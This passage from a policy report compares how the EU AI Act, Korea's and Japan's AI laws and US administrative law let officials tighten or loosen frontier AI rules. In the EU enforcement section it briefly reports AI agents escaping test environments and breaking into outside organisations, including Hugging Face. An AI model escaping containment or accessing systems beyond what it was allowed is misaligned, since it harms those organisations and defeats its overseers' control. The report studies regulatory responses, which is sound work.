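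Korean law, for example, kept delivery robots off pavements until the government exempted some trials from late 2019. In November 2023, an act amended by the Assembly lifted the ban for robots with a safety certificate. Regulators could base the safety requirement partly on experience from the trials.

Under the sandbox, the company benefits if a ministry does not respond. Congress chose the opposite default for the drug GHB in 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*, Congress gave the Attorney General a deadline to list the drug and provided that GHB would be treated as listed if the Attorney General failed to act. Officials with too little time or staff will often miss deadlines, so the default can matter as much as the power itself.

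| Case | Who held the power | What led them to use it | Direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl variants | DEA | Overdose deaths | Tighter | Over four years from the first variant to the class ban |
| Methoxetamine | British ministers | A new drug on open sale | Tighter | At most about six weeks |
| AI chips | BIS | Rivalry with China, then also industry protests, trade talks and a scandal | Both | From the day of publication to several months |
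| 2023 reporting duties | The president | Concern about frontier models, then an election | Tighter, then revoked | About 90 days to start, one day to end |
| 737 MAX | The FAA, which passed work to Boeing | Workload and competition, then two crashes | Looser, then tighter | Years to loosen, days to ground the aircraft |
| Korean sandbox | Several ministries | Applications from companies | Looser by design | 30 days for an answer |

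### Famous cases and unused powers

These cases can't show how often governments tighten or loosen rules, because they are all prominent and may not be typical. Suppose officials hold 100 delegated powers. They use 25 to tighten rules and 15 to loosen them, and never use the other 60. Newspapers report 20 of the tightenings, because they responded to emergencies, and three of the loosenings, because accidents followed. A reader who collected these reports would find tightening in 87 per cent of cases, although officials used only a quarter of their powers to tighten rules.

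The bias can also go the other way. The FAA's delegation to Boeing is well known because two aircraft crashed, but the agency had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer. The chip controls are less affected by this bias because they include every major decision about one technology, whether it loosened or tightened the rules, but one agency's record can't support a general rule.

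Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, avoided the problem by starting from the statutes. They identified all 390 federal statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave agencies in the US Department of the Interior power to make rules, then checked whether any final rule cited each statute as its authority. Only 160 of the statutes (41 per cent) led to at least one rule. The figure was 63 per cent (45 of 72) for statutes that required a rule, using words such as "shall issue", and 36 per cent (115 of 318) for those that merely allowed one.

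Once the department had formally proposed a rule, it finished about 80 per cent of the time, so most unused powers never led to a proposal. Even where Congress had clearly required a rule, the department issued none under more than a third of the statutes. Some unused powers may not have been needed, and the study doesn't count guidance or assess how strict the rules were. It also covers only one department, whose work includes parks, wildlife and public land, and its data on rules end in 1990. But Korea's government has also used few of its powers over frontier models.

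### Whether business comments change the rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of lobbying in American rulemaking, analysed more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Only businesses' comments influenced the content of the final rules, and they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the comments.

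*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) reviews studies that suggest how this happens. In one, coders compared the draft and final versions of 40 rules with nearly 1,500 comments and found that the rules tended to change in the direction the comments favoured. Agencies responded less to interest groups when Congress had given clear instructions. If that holds elsewhere, the vague wording of a framework statute gives lobbyists more influence over the rules. Research on 36 transport rules also found signs that companies could block unwelcome proposals before officials published a draft, which would fit the low rate at which agencies use their powers.

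Newer work supports the finding about business with a better measure. In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 25 corporate governance rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) finished between 2007 and 2023, and more than 6,600 comment letters. They used a language model to classify each letter as favouring managers or shareholders. They also checked which letters the SEC cited when it explained a change to a rule, and whether the commenter had wanted that change.

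About 96 per cent of listed companies' letters favoured managers, compared with 29 per cent of academics' and 8 per cent of individuals'. The SEC cited companies' letters 69 per cent more often than academics'. On balance, companies' letters also led to more changes in the direction their writers wanted, by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

Du and colleagues used share prices to test whether the SEC proposes strict rules expecting to soften them, whatever companies write. Over three days around a final rule's release, shares fell by 0.7 per cent, relative to the market, in companies that had won a change favouring managers. They rose by 0.7 per cent in companies that had commented without such success. If everyone had expected the SEC to soften the rules, prices should have moved little. The test shows that the results surprised investors, but it can't prove that a particular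 letter caused a change. Companies can also sue the SEC, which may give it a stronger reason than a Korean ministry has to take their letters seriously.

Business influence seems real in American rulemaking, but other evidence limits the claim. Yackee notes that some earlier researchers found few major changes between draft and final rules. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) found no connection between employing former officials as lobbyists and success in changing rules, so not all the usual explanations for business influence are supported.

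### Whether procedure makes officials slow

Dickinson's claim that procedural steps stop agencies from updating their rules has less empirical support. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that they could issue many rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements were sometimes associated with faster completion, although this advantage shrank or reversed for proposals that had been pending for a long time. Statutory deadlines shortened the time from proposal to final rule. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990 and also found little sign of a serious slowdown.

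Critics think these studies miss the real harm. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* replies that nobody can call a rule timely without a standard for how long is too long, and that many people who know the agencies' work think delay causes serious problems. Studies of how quickly officials finish proposed rules also can't detect whether a demanding procedure discourages them from proposing some rules at all.

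These results suggest that cutting consultation in Korea and Japan would save less time than supporters of the cuts hope. Consultation periods of a few weeks explain little of MSIT's delay with its frontier notice.

### Conditions that favour tightening

Visible harm preceded the fentanyl ban and the grounding of the MAX. Frontier AI has caused some visible harm, with agents breaking into outside computer systems, but nothing comparable to two air crashes. Governments don't always wait for a disaster, though, and models' growing cyber capabilities helped move Japan towards binding rules. It may be harder to show the public that a model could help someone make a pathogen, because a convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous.

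A security mandate also makes an agency more likely to tighten rules. BIS tightened the chip controls repeatedly because its job includes protecting national security, and the law exempts it from public consultation. Japan's planned duties also concern security threats, so security officials should have a strong interest in them. In Korea, by contrast, a ministry whose job includes promoting AI is responsible for Article 32. Even with a security mandate, rules can be loosened for other reasons. The United States suspended its affiliates rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and a government could bargain away a safety rule too.

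Lobbying against tighter frontier AI rules should be weaker in Korea and Japan than in the United States, because most frontier developers are based outside both countries. This is probably the strongest reason to expect Korea and Japan to tighten their rules. But foreign developers have large trade associations, and both governments are funding models that they may later have to regulate.

The Interior Department's record suggests that it also matters whether the law requires officials to act. Korea's threshold has no fixed review date, so a minister can simply leave it unchanged. Judging by other technologies, the Korean and Japanese governments will probably tighten frontier rules quickly after a serious cyberattack or a frightening demonstration. Between such events, they are more likely to leave their powers unused, or to loosen the rules when a favoured company asks.

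## How the EU AI Act adapts, compared with a framework statute

The EU AI Act depends less on officials' willingness to act than a framework statute does. The Act itself sets a compute threshold for general-purpose models and lists their developers' safety duties, so those duties would have begun in August 2025 even if the European Commission had written no further rules. The Commission can adjust parts of the Act's rules, but either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block some of its most important changes.

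### How general-purpose models entered the act

The Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems into risk categories by purpose. Software that diagnosed patients would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, didn't fit this scheme. The same model could help with a diagnosis, write a poem and produce code for a power station, so it belonged in several categories at once. The European Parliament pressed for separate rules, and the final act has a chapter on general-purpose models that applies however customers use them.

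The drafters had deliberately defined AI broadly so that the law would cover techniques nobody had invented yet. The definition covered ChatGPT, but that wasn't enough, because the draft based its duties on a system's purpose and the new models had no particular purpose. Broad wording helps when a new technology is a version of something legislators had in mind, but not when the law's basic categories no longer fit. The EU could replace the categories because the act was still a draft. If legislators had adopted it in October 2022, they would have needed an amending act within weeks.

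This is a good argument against relying on broad definitions, but a weaker one against delegation. If a statute let the government add whole categories of AI by decree, officials could have added general-purpose models within months. Neither Korea nor the EU has gone that far. If the next serious danger came from thousands of small, specialised models working together, none of which needed much compute, the Korean cabinet couldn't bring them under Article 32 by changing a number, nor could the Commission bring them under the EU's chapter on general-purpose models.

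### How a model comes under the safety duties

The EU's extra safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which usually means models with "high-impact capabilities". Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, so the duties can begin without a decision by an official. The developer has to notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer's arguments must be based on what the model can do.

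The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Officials can also consider capability tests, the number of users, and the model's access to tools, according to a European Commission Q&A.

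DeepSeek-V3's estimated training compute is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the Korean one. If testers found that such a model could help users make a pathogen, the Commission could designate that model alone. To cover the same model, the Korean cabinet would have to lower its threshold by a factor of 30 and perhaps drop the condition on state-of-the-art technology. Those changes could also bring many less dangerous models under the rules.

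The Commission can designate a model without a vote in Parliament or the Council. But the act sets no deadline for designation, so a dangerous model could stay outside the safety duties while officials deliberate. The developer can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

To change the threshold itself, the Commission needs a delegated act, a measure that can amend non-essential parts of a law. The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure:

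1. The Commission prepares a draft and consults experts from every member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both say they won't object.

Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either opposes renewal.

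Parliament could veto an attempt by the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP to please developers, whereas Korea's National Assembly has no vote on a similar change. But the Council could also veto an attempt to lower the threshold, so developers who fail to persuade the Commission can still lobby national governments.

The act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Mandatory wording seemed to help in the US Interior Department, but here the Commission decides what is necessary, and it has no deadline. It's also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. The act mentions algorithmic improvements, which would justify lowering it. But the Commission explains that the threshold should keep singling out the most advanced models, which would justify raising it as training runs grow. A higher threshold would no longer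 cover older models that are still dangerous. The Commission could avoid this by keeping the old threshold and adding a higher one for the most advanced models, an option it mentions.

The Commission can use delegated acts to widen the group of developers that owe the safety duties, but it can't use them to add new duties. Article 55 contains those duties, and Article 97's list of delegated powers doesn't include it.

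### The code, the standards and the reviews

Article 55 is fairly short. It requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted with companies, academics and civil society, contains more specific instructions.

*Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Chio, Song and colleagues, explains the code for Korean companies on behalf of Korea's AI Safety Institute. The act required a code by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, about ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties it covers began. If the code had not been ready by August, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have issued common rules instead, though it was not obliged to. It would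 have done so through an implementing act, a binding measure that specifies how to carry out existing duties.

The guidebook lists 27 organisations that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. They have the same legal duties for any model the act covers but must prove compliance another way, which may be harder, according to Chio and colleagues.

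The code is meant to serve until harmonised standards are ready. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The guidebook puts their adoption at August 2027 or later, at least two years after the frontier duties began.

| Instrument | Who can start it | Who can block it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Nobody needs to; the developer must notify the Commission | The Commission can accept a developer's rebuttal | Two weeks to notify |
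| Designation below the threshold | The Commission, alone or after an alert from the panel | No political veto; the developer can seek reassessment or go to court | No deadline |
| New threshold or designation criteria | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council | Usually three to six months after adoption, plus drafting |
| Code of practice | The AI Office, with outside experts | No one company, but any company can refuse to sign | The first was ten weeks late |
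| Harmonised standards | The Commission requests them | Standards bodies, if they can't agree | August 2027 or later |
| Periodic review | The Commission, on dates in the act | Parliament or the Council can reject any resulting bill | Yearly for bans and the high-risk list, every four years for broader parts |

Of the items in the table, only the reviews can lead to a change in the act's basic structure, and they lead only to a proposal. A four-year cycle is very slow for frontier models. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would use 625 times as much compute by the end of one cycle.

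### What the Commission has used

The 10^25 threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, more than two and a half years after negotiators agreed on it. The 2025 guidelines set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of models between the two thresholds must meet duties on documentation, copyright and training data, but not the extra safety duties. The guidelines also introduced the one-third rule for companies that modify models. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the 10^25 threshold, or published the list of systemic-risk models that the act requires.

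Enforcement has moved faster. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a date set in the act. On 20 July it had adopted procedural rules covering access to models and source code, the appointment of outside experts, and companies' rights of defence, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). The AI Office can now demand information, test models, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, tens of thousands of times the Korean maximum.

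On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents some of the companies, so the account is first-hand but not neutral.

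Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the Commission's questions about how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright, so a count of all the requests would exaggerate how much of the early enforcement concerned frontier safety.

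The agent incidents of summer 2026 then tested the regime. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ["EU threatens AI providers with model recall"]). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control.

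Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Under Japan's act, the government could only have asked again. South Korea's MSIT has the legal power to investigate but has mostly suspended it.

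Constantin notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model was already on the EU market when it escaped, since its developer would then owe safety duties for it. If the exemption does apply, the Commission can't change it, because none of its delegated powers covers it. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the act, and until they did, a developer could argue that the AI Office had no authority to ask how it contains an unreleased model.

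A request for information is also the mildest of the AI Office's formal powers. The office still calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" on the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its staff may be too small to do much more. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

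### The Digital Omnibus

While the Commission prepared to enforce the frontier rules, legislators loosened other parts of the act. The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. It entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*. Most of the rules on high-risk AI were due to start six days after that.

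The final terms affect several groups of companies:

- **Listed high-risk uses**, such as hiring, education and credit scoring: the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- **High-risk AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices and machinery: the start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
- **Watermarks:** providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.
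- **Staff training:** companies must now support their staff's AI literacy, where the act had required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- **New bans:** since 2 December 2026 the act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The two main postponements appear in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes them to the late standards and to member states' delays in setting up their own authorities.

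The law firm Hwawoo, quoted in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* ("EU AI Act enforcement begins in earnest") (이 and 남, 2026), told Korean companies that the EU had postponed the deadline, not the requirements. That is mostly right, but someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in 2027 will have less protection than under the original act. The amending law also weakened the literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025, so an unofficial guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is wrong to maintain that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

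The Omnibus also gave the Commission a new delegated power to limit some of the act's requirements for AI in regulated products if other EU law provides equal protection. This power can only reduce duties, and Parliament or the Council can block such a measure, as they can with a threshold change.

None of this postponed the frontier duties. The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 and 52, and enforcement began on schedule, perhaps partly because the chapter on general-purpose models is much less detailed than the rest of the act. A few large developers could start with broad duties and a code, while thousands of companies with high-risk systems were waiting for standards. For frontier models, the EU's approach resembles the one Schuett and colleagues recommend, with broad principles in the act and supervision while practice matures. The act is therefore only partly an example of a detailed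 statute.

### The three acts compared

| | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier duties that apply without further rules** | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Only in outline: Article 32 states the duties, but a decree sets the threshold and a notice the methods | None, apart from a duty to cooperate with government measures |
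| **Powers to tighten** | Designate single models; change thresholds and designation criteria; specify existing duties if the code is inadequate | Change the threshold and other conditions by decree; set methods and reporting deadlines by notice | Issue plans, guidelines and advice; binding duties need a new act |
| **Checks on loosening** | An act to remove duties or delay their start; Parliament or Council can veto a higher threshold | An act to remove Article 32; no vote on a higher threshold or a longer grace period | Little to loosen; the cabinet can rewrite the plan by itself |
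| **Penalties** | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; possible recall | Up to 30 million won, usually after a defied order; possible suspension of a service | None at present; a bill is in preparation |
| **Time from adoption to binding frontier duties** | Almost 14 months; almost 26 to enforcement | Almost 13 months; at least 25 to fines | No duties after 18 months |

The last row gives no support to the expectation that a framework statute reaches its first binding rule sooner. The EU adopted its act on 13 June 2024 and Korea adopted its own on 26 December 2024. Both took a little over a year to start the frontier duties and about another year before companies faced fines, so Korea did not save time by leaving the details for later. It didn't save time in parliament either, since it took more than five years from the first bill to the start of the duties, compared with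 a little over four years from proposal to duties in the EU. Two cases can't establish a rule, and political turmoil may have slowed Korea down.

The EU and Korea also differ in who controls the delay before enforcement. EU legislators fixed its length, and the Commission couldn't extend it without a new act. In Korea, the ministry chose the grace period and can extend it. The EU's AI Office could still have chosen not to send any requests after August, and a veto by Parliament or the Council wouldn't have changed that. The checks in the table apply to the text of the rules and don't protect against an official who doesn't enforce them.

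The EU's design is better protected against reluctant officials. Even if the Commission had done nothing, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would have had safety duties and risked a large fine once enforcement began. Opponents must win votes in two institutions to weaken those duties, and the Omnibus shows how public that process is. The Commission can also act against one dangerous model without covering every other model of its size.

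The best argument for a framework statute comes from the EU act's history. Legislators could adapt the act to ChatGPT because they hadn't finished it. They can't count on the next unexpected advance coming before a vote, and amending the finished act through the Omnibus took eight months, even though the Commission wanted it and a deadline was approaching. A cabinet with a broad enough power could respond in two months. Korea's government doesn't have a power that broad, but it can do some things that the Commission can't. To make developers report near misses, MSIT could widen its definition of an incident by notice, probably within one or two months. The AI Act defines a serious incident in its own text, so a general duty to report near misses would probably need an amendment, though the Commission could ask for such reports in the voluntary code.

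## How US courts limit delegated AI rules

An American agency would usually need much longer than Korea's MSIT to change a rule such as the definition of an AI incident, and a company that disliked the change could ask a court to strike it down. A court can do so if the agency followed the wrong procedure, gave poor reasons, or claimed a power that Congress never gave it. In theory, a court can also strike down the statute that delegates the power. Any framework statute on frontier AI, including the bills now before Congress that would create a new regulator, would have to pass these tests.

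### Making and repealing rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the normal procedure for federal agencies, known as notice and comment. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes the steps:

1. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. Anyone can comment, and the agency has to respond.
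3. The agency publishes the final rule.
4. The rule takes effect, usually after at least 30 to 60 days.

Reaching the third step takes several months to several years. If a rule has large economic effects, a White House office also reviews its costs and benefits, which typically adds several months. An agency that has "good cause", such as an emergency, can skip the consultation or the final wait. BIS waived the wait for one of its chip rules in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure for a particular kind of rule.

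A company harmed by a rule can ask a court to find the rule "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its choice, not whether they agree with the policy. If an agency set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and ignored comments showing that much smaller models had the same dangerous abilities, a court could send the rule back to the agency.

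An agency that wants to loosen a rule faces the same tests, because the APA treats amendment and repeal as rulemaking. In the leading case, from 1983, the insurer State Farm challenged the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary, partly because officials had not considered keeping a requirement for airbags alone. A new government that wanted to raise an AI threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP would have to consult, address the evidence behind the old figure and give reasons for the change.

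Leaving a rule unenforced is much easier than repealing it. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Judges can order an agency to act only where the law clearly requires a specific step. The Commerce Department could therefore ignore much of the AI Diffusion Rule long before repealing it.

### Who decides what an unclear statute means

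Fishing companies brought the case that ended judges' deference to agencies. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) explains that federal law lets officials place observers on fishing boats and names three groups that may have to pay for them. The companies that sued caught Atlantic herring and were not in any of these groups, but the fisheries agency made them pay. Lower courts upheld the agency's rule under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently.

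In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's expertise persuasive.

LawAI illustrates the difference with a dispute over "small electric motors", for which Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards. In 2010 the department defined these as motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not "small". A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would probably choose whichever definition it thought fitted the statute better. It could likewise reject a regulator's interpretation of an undefined phrase such as "frontier model".

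Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that courts would now help to answer the question "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" LawAI thinks this probably overstates the effect, because Congress can still tell an agency to define a term. The majority gave an example from nuclear law. Companies must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must define that phrase by regulation. Congress could likewise tell an agency to define terms in a law on frontier models.

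### Powers that need clear words

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to use a power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. In 2015 the agency set limits that, in practice, required the industry to move from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The court held, by six to three, that Congress had not clearly given the EPA that much control over the country's electricity supply.

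Another 2022 case is closer to AI safety. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had ordered large employers to require that their workers be vaccinated against Covid or tested regularly, which affected 84 million people. OSHA relied on a statute about "safe and healthful working conditions", and the court found those words too general to support the order.

A tariff case in February 2026 tested the major questions doctrine on a president. Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the power to regulate importation did not include a power to tax. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine, while Justice Kagan and two others thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Regulatory Review's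 *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine now looked "more tenuous".

The major questions doctrine probably remains strong for domestic rules on companies. All six justices in the *West Virginia* majority were still on the court in June 2026. Three of them dissented in the tariff case, but the main dissent, by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued for a foreign affairs exception, and he had endorsed the doctrine for domestic rules in 2025. A licensing requirement for American developers would probably count as domestic, even if Congress adopted it for security reasons. Controls on exporting model weights might be safer, because Kavanaugh's group could treat them as foreign affairs and Kagan's group has not relied on the doctrine.

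### How much Congress can delegate

Courts can strike down a statute under the non-delegation doctrine, whereas the major questions doctrine only affects how they read one. Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency discretion if it also provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it, which means a general policy and some boundaries. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. One of those statutes let the president ban certain shipments of petroleum without any criterion. The other let him approve codes of fair competition for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy.

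The latest major challenge concerned a fund that subsidises telecoms services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. American telecoms companies pay part of their revenue into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set that share at 25.2 per cent for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, sued because Congress had set no numerical limit on how much the FCC could collect.

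In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld a statute that told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount for a fund. They read "sufficient" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. Someone who asks for "sufficient" food for five people, for example, does not want 500 boxes of pizza. Congress had also specified whom the fund should help and which kinds of service it could support.

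Parts of the ruling would help an AI regulator. Congress had described the subsidised services as "evolving", and the majority accepted this because a fixed list would have become obsolete. The FCC could also let a private company prepare its figures because the FCC made the final decision. An AI agency could probably use outside testers or standards bodies in the same way. But the court repeated that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote the 2025 dissent, which two other justices joined. In an earlier case, he had wanted Congress to make every relevant policy decision itself.

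### An independent AI regulator

Ritchie and colleagues wanted Britain to have an independent AI regulator. Congress can no longer create one in the usual American form because of a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, the president could dismiss the FTC's five members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

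On 29 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional and overruled a precedent from 1935. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. They held that the FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, enforces them against companies and brings lawsuits. The same day, the court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

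An AI regulator has no such tradition to rely on. If it wrote and enforced binding rules, a new president could probably replace its leaders on the first day. The new leaders would need notice and comment to repeal the rules, but they could stop enforcing them at once. The leaders of a body that only tested models and gave advice might stay protected from removal, because the court did not decide whether offices without executive power can have that protection. But then someone under the president's control would have to turn the body's findings into orders.

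Congress can still require the Senate to approve the regulator's leaders, and it can set voting rules. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to change a rule. The president's party couldn't loosen a safety rule alone. The president could dismiss the two opponents, but the remaining three would still lack the fourth vote until the Senate approved a replacement. The four-vote requirement would also let two members block an urgent proposal to tighten a rule. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

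### Defining "frontier model"

LawAI compares putting the definition in a statute with putting it in a regulation. An agency can update a regulation much more easily than Congress can amend a statute, and it can draw on more expertise. A statutory definition is harder to strike down, because a company can't challenge it on the ground that an agency exceeded the power Congress delegated. Congress can also combine the two by putting a broad definition in the statute and letting the agency update a more technical one.

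President Biden's 2023 executive order had this structure. It described the dangerous abilities of the models it was meant to cover, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for the reporting duties and update them regularly. The threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the department set those conditions.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how a small drafting change can weaken a definition. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model had in 2024. The second test would have kept up with more efficient training. Legislators later removed it and limited coverage to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A state agency could have revised the compute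 threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

If the price of a chip-hour fell from the $2 assumed earlier to below $1.44, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million. Its developer would have had no obligations under the bill, even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to a tenth of its original level.

Sometimes the measure itself stops working. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of operations they could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, but the measure eventually became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. A power to change the limit would not have solved this problem.

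LawAI imagines a similar failure for AI, in which Congress creates a licensing system and lets BIS set the technical conditions. BIS uses a compute threshold, but ten years later a new kind of AI reaches frontier abilities with very little compute. BIS adds a capability test, and a developer sues. Even though Congress told BIS to update the conditions, a court might decide that it had not clearly authorised licensing on that basis.

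LawAI also suggests that a statute could cover models whose risks are still unknown, much as American chemicals law does for new substances. Models would leave the category once officials understood them well. This could work for reporting and testing but would be a poor basis for licensing, because a well-understood model would no longer need a license even if officials knew it could help someone make a pathogen.

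### If Congress said only "ensure frontier AI is safe"

Suppose Congress creates an AI agency and gives it one main instruction:

> The Administrator shall ensure that frontier AI is safe.

The agency then requires approval before anyone releases a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer sues.

| Challenge | Developer's argument | Agency's answer | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The agency cut the consultation short | It took comments for 60 days and answered them | The agency, if its account is true |
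| Meaning of the statute | "Ensure" doesn't include a power to forbid releases | Nobody can ensure safety without being able to stop an unsafe model | Probably the developer |
| Major questions | Congress must say clearly if a product used across the economy needs government approval | Congress created the agency for this purpose | Probably the developer |
| Non-delegation | "Safe" is no guide at all | Courts have accepted standards such as "requisite to protect the public health" | Probably the agency |
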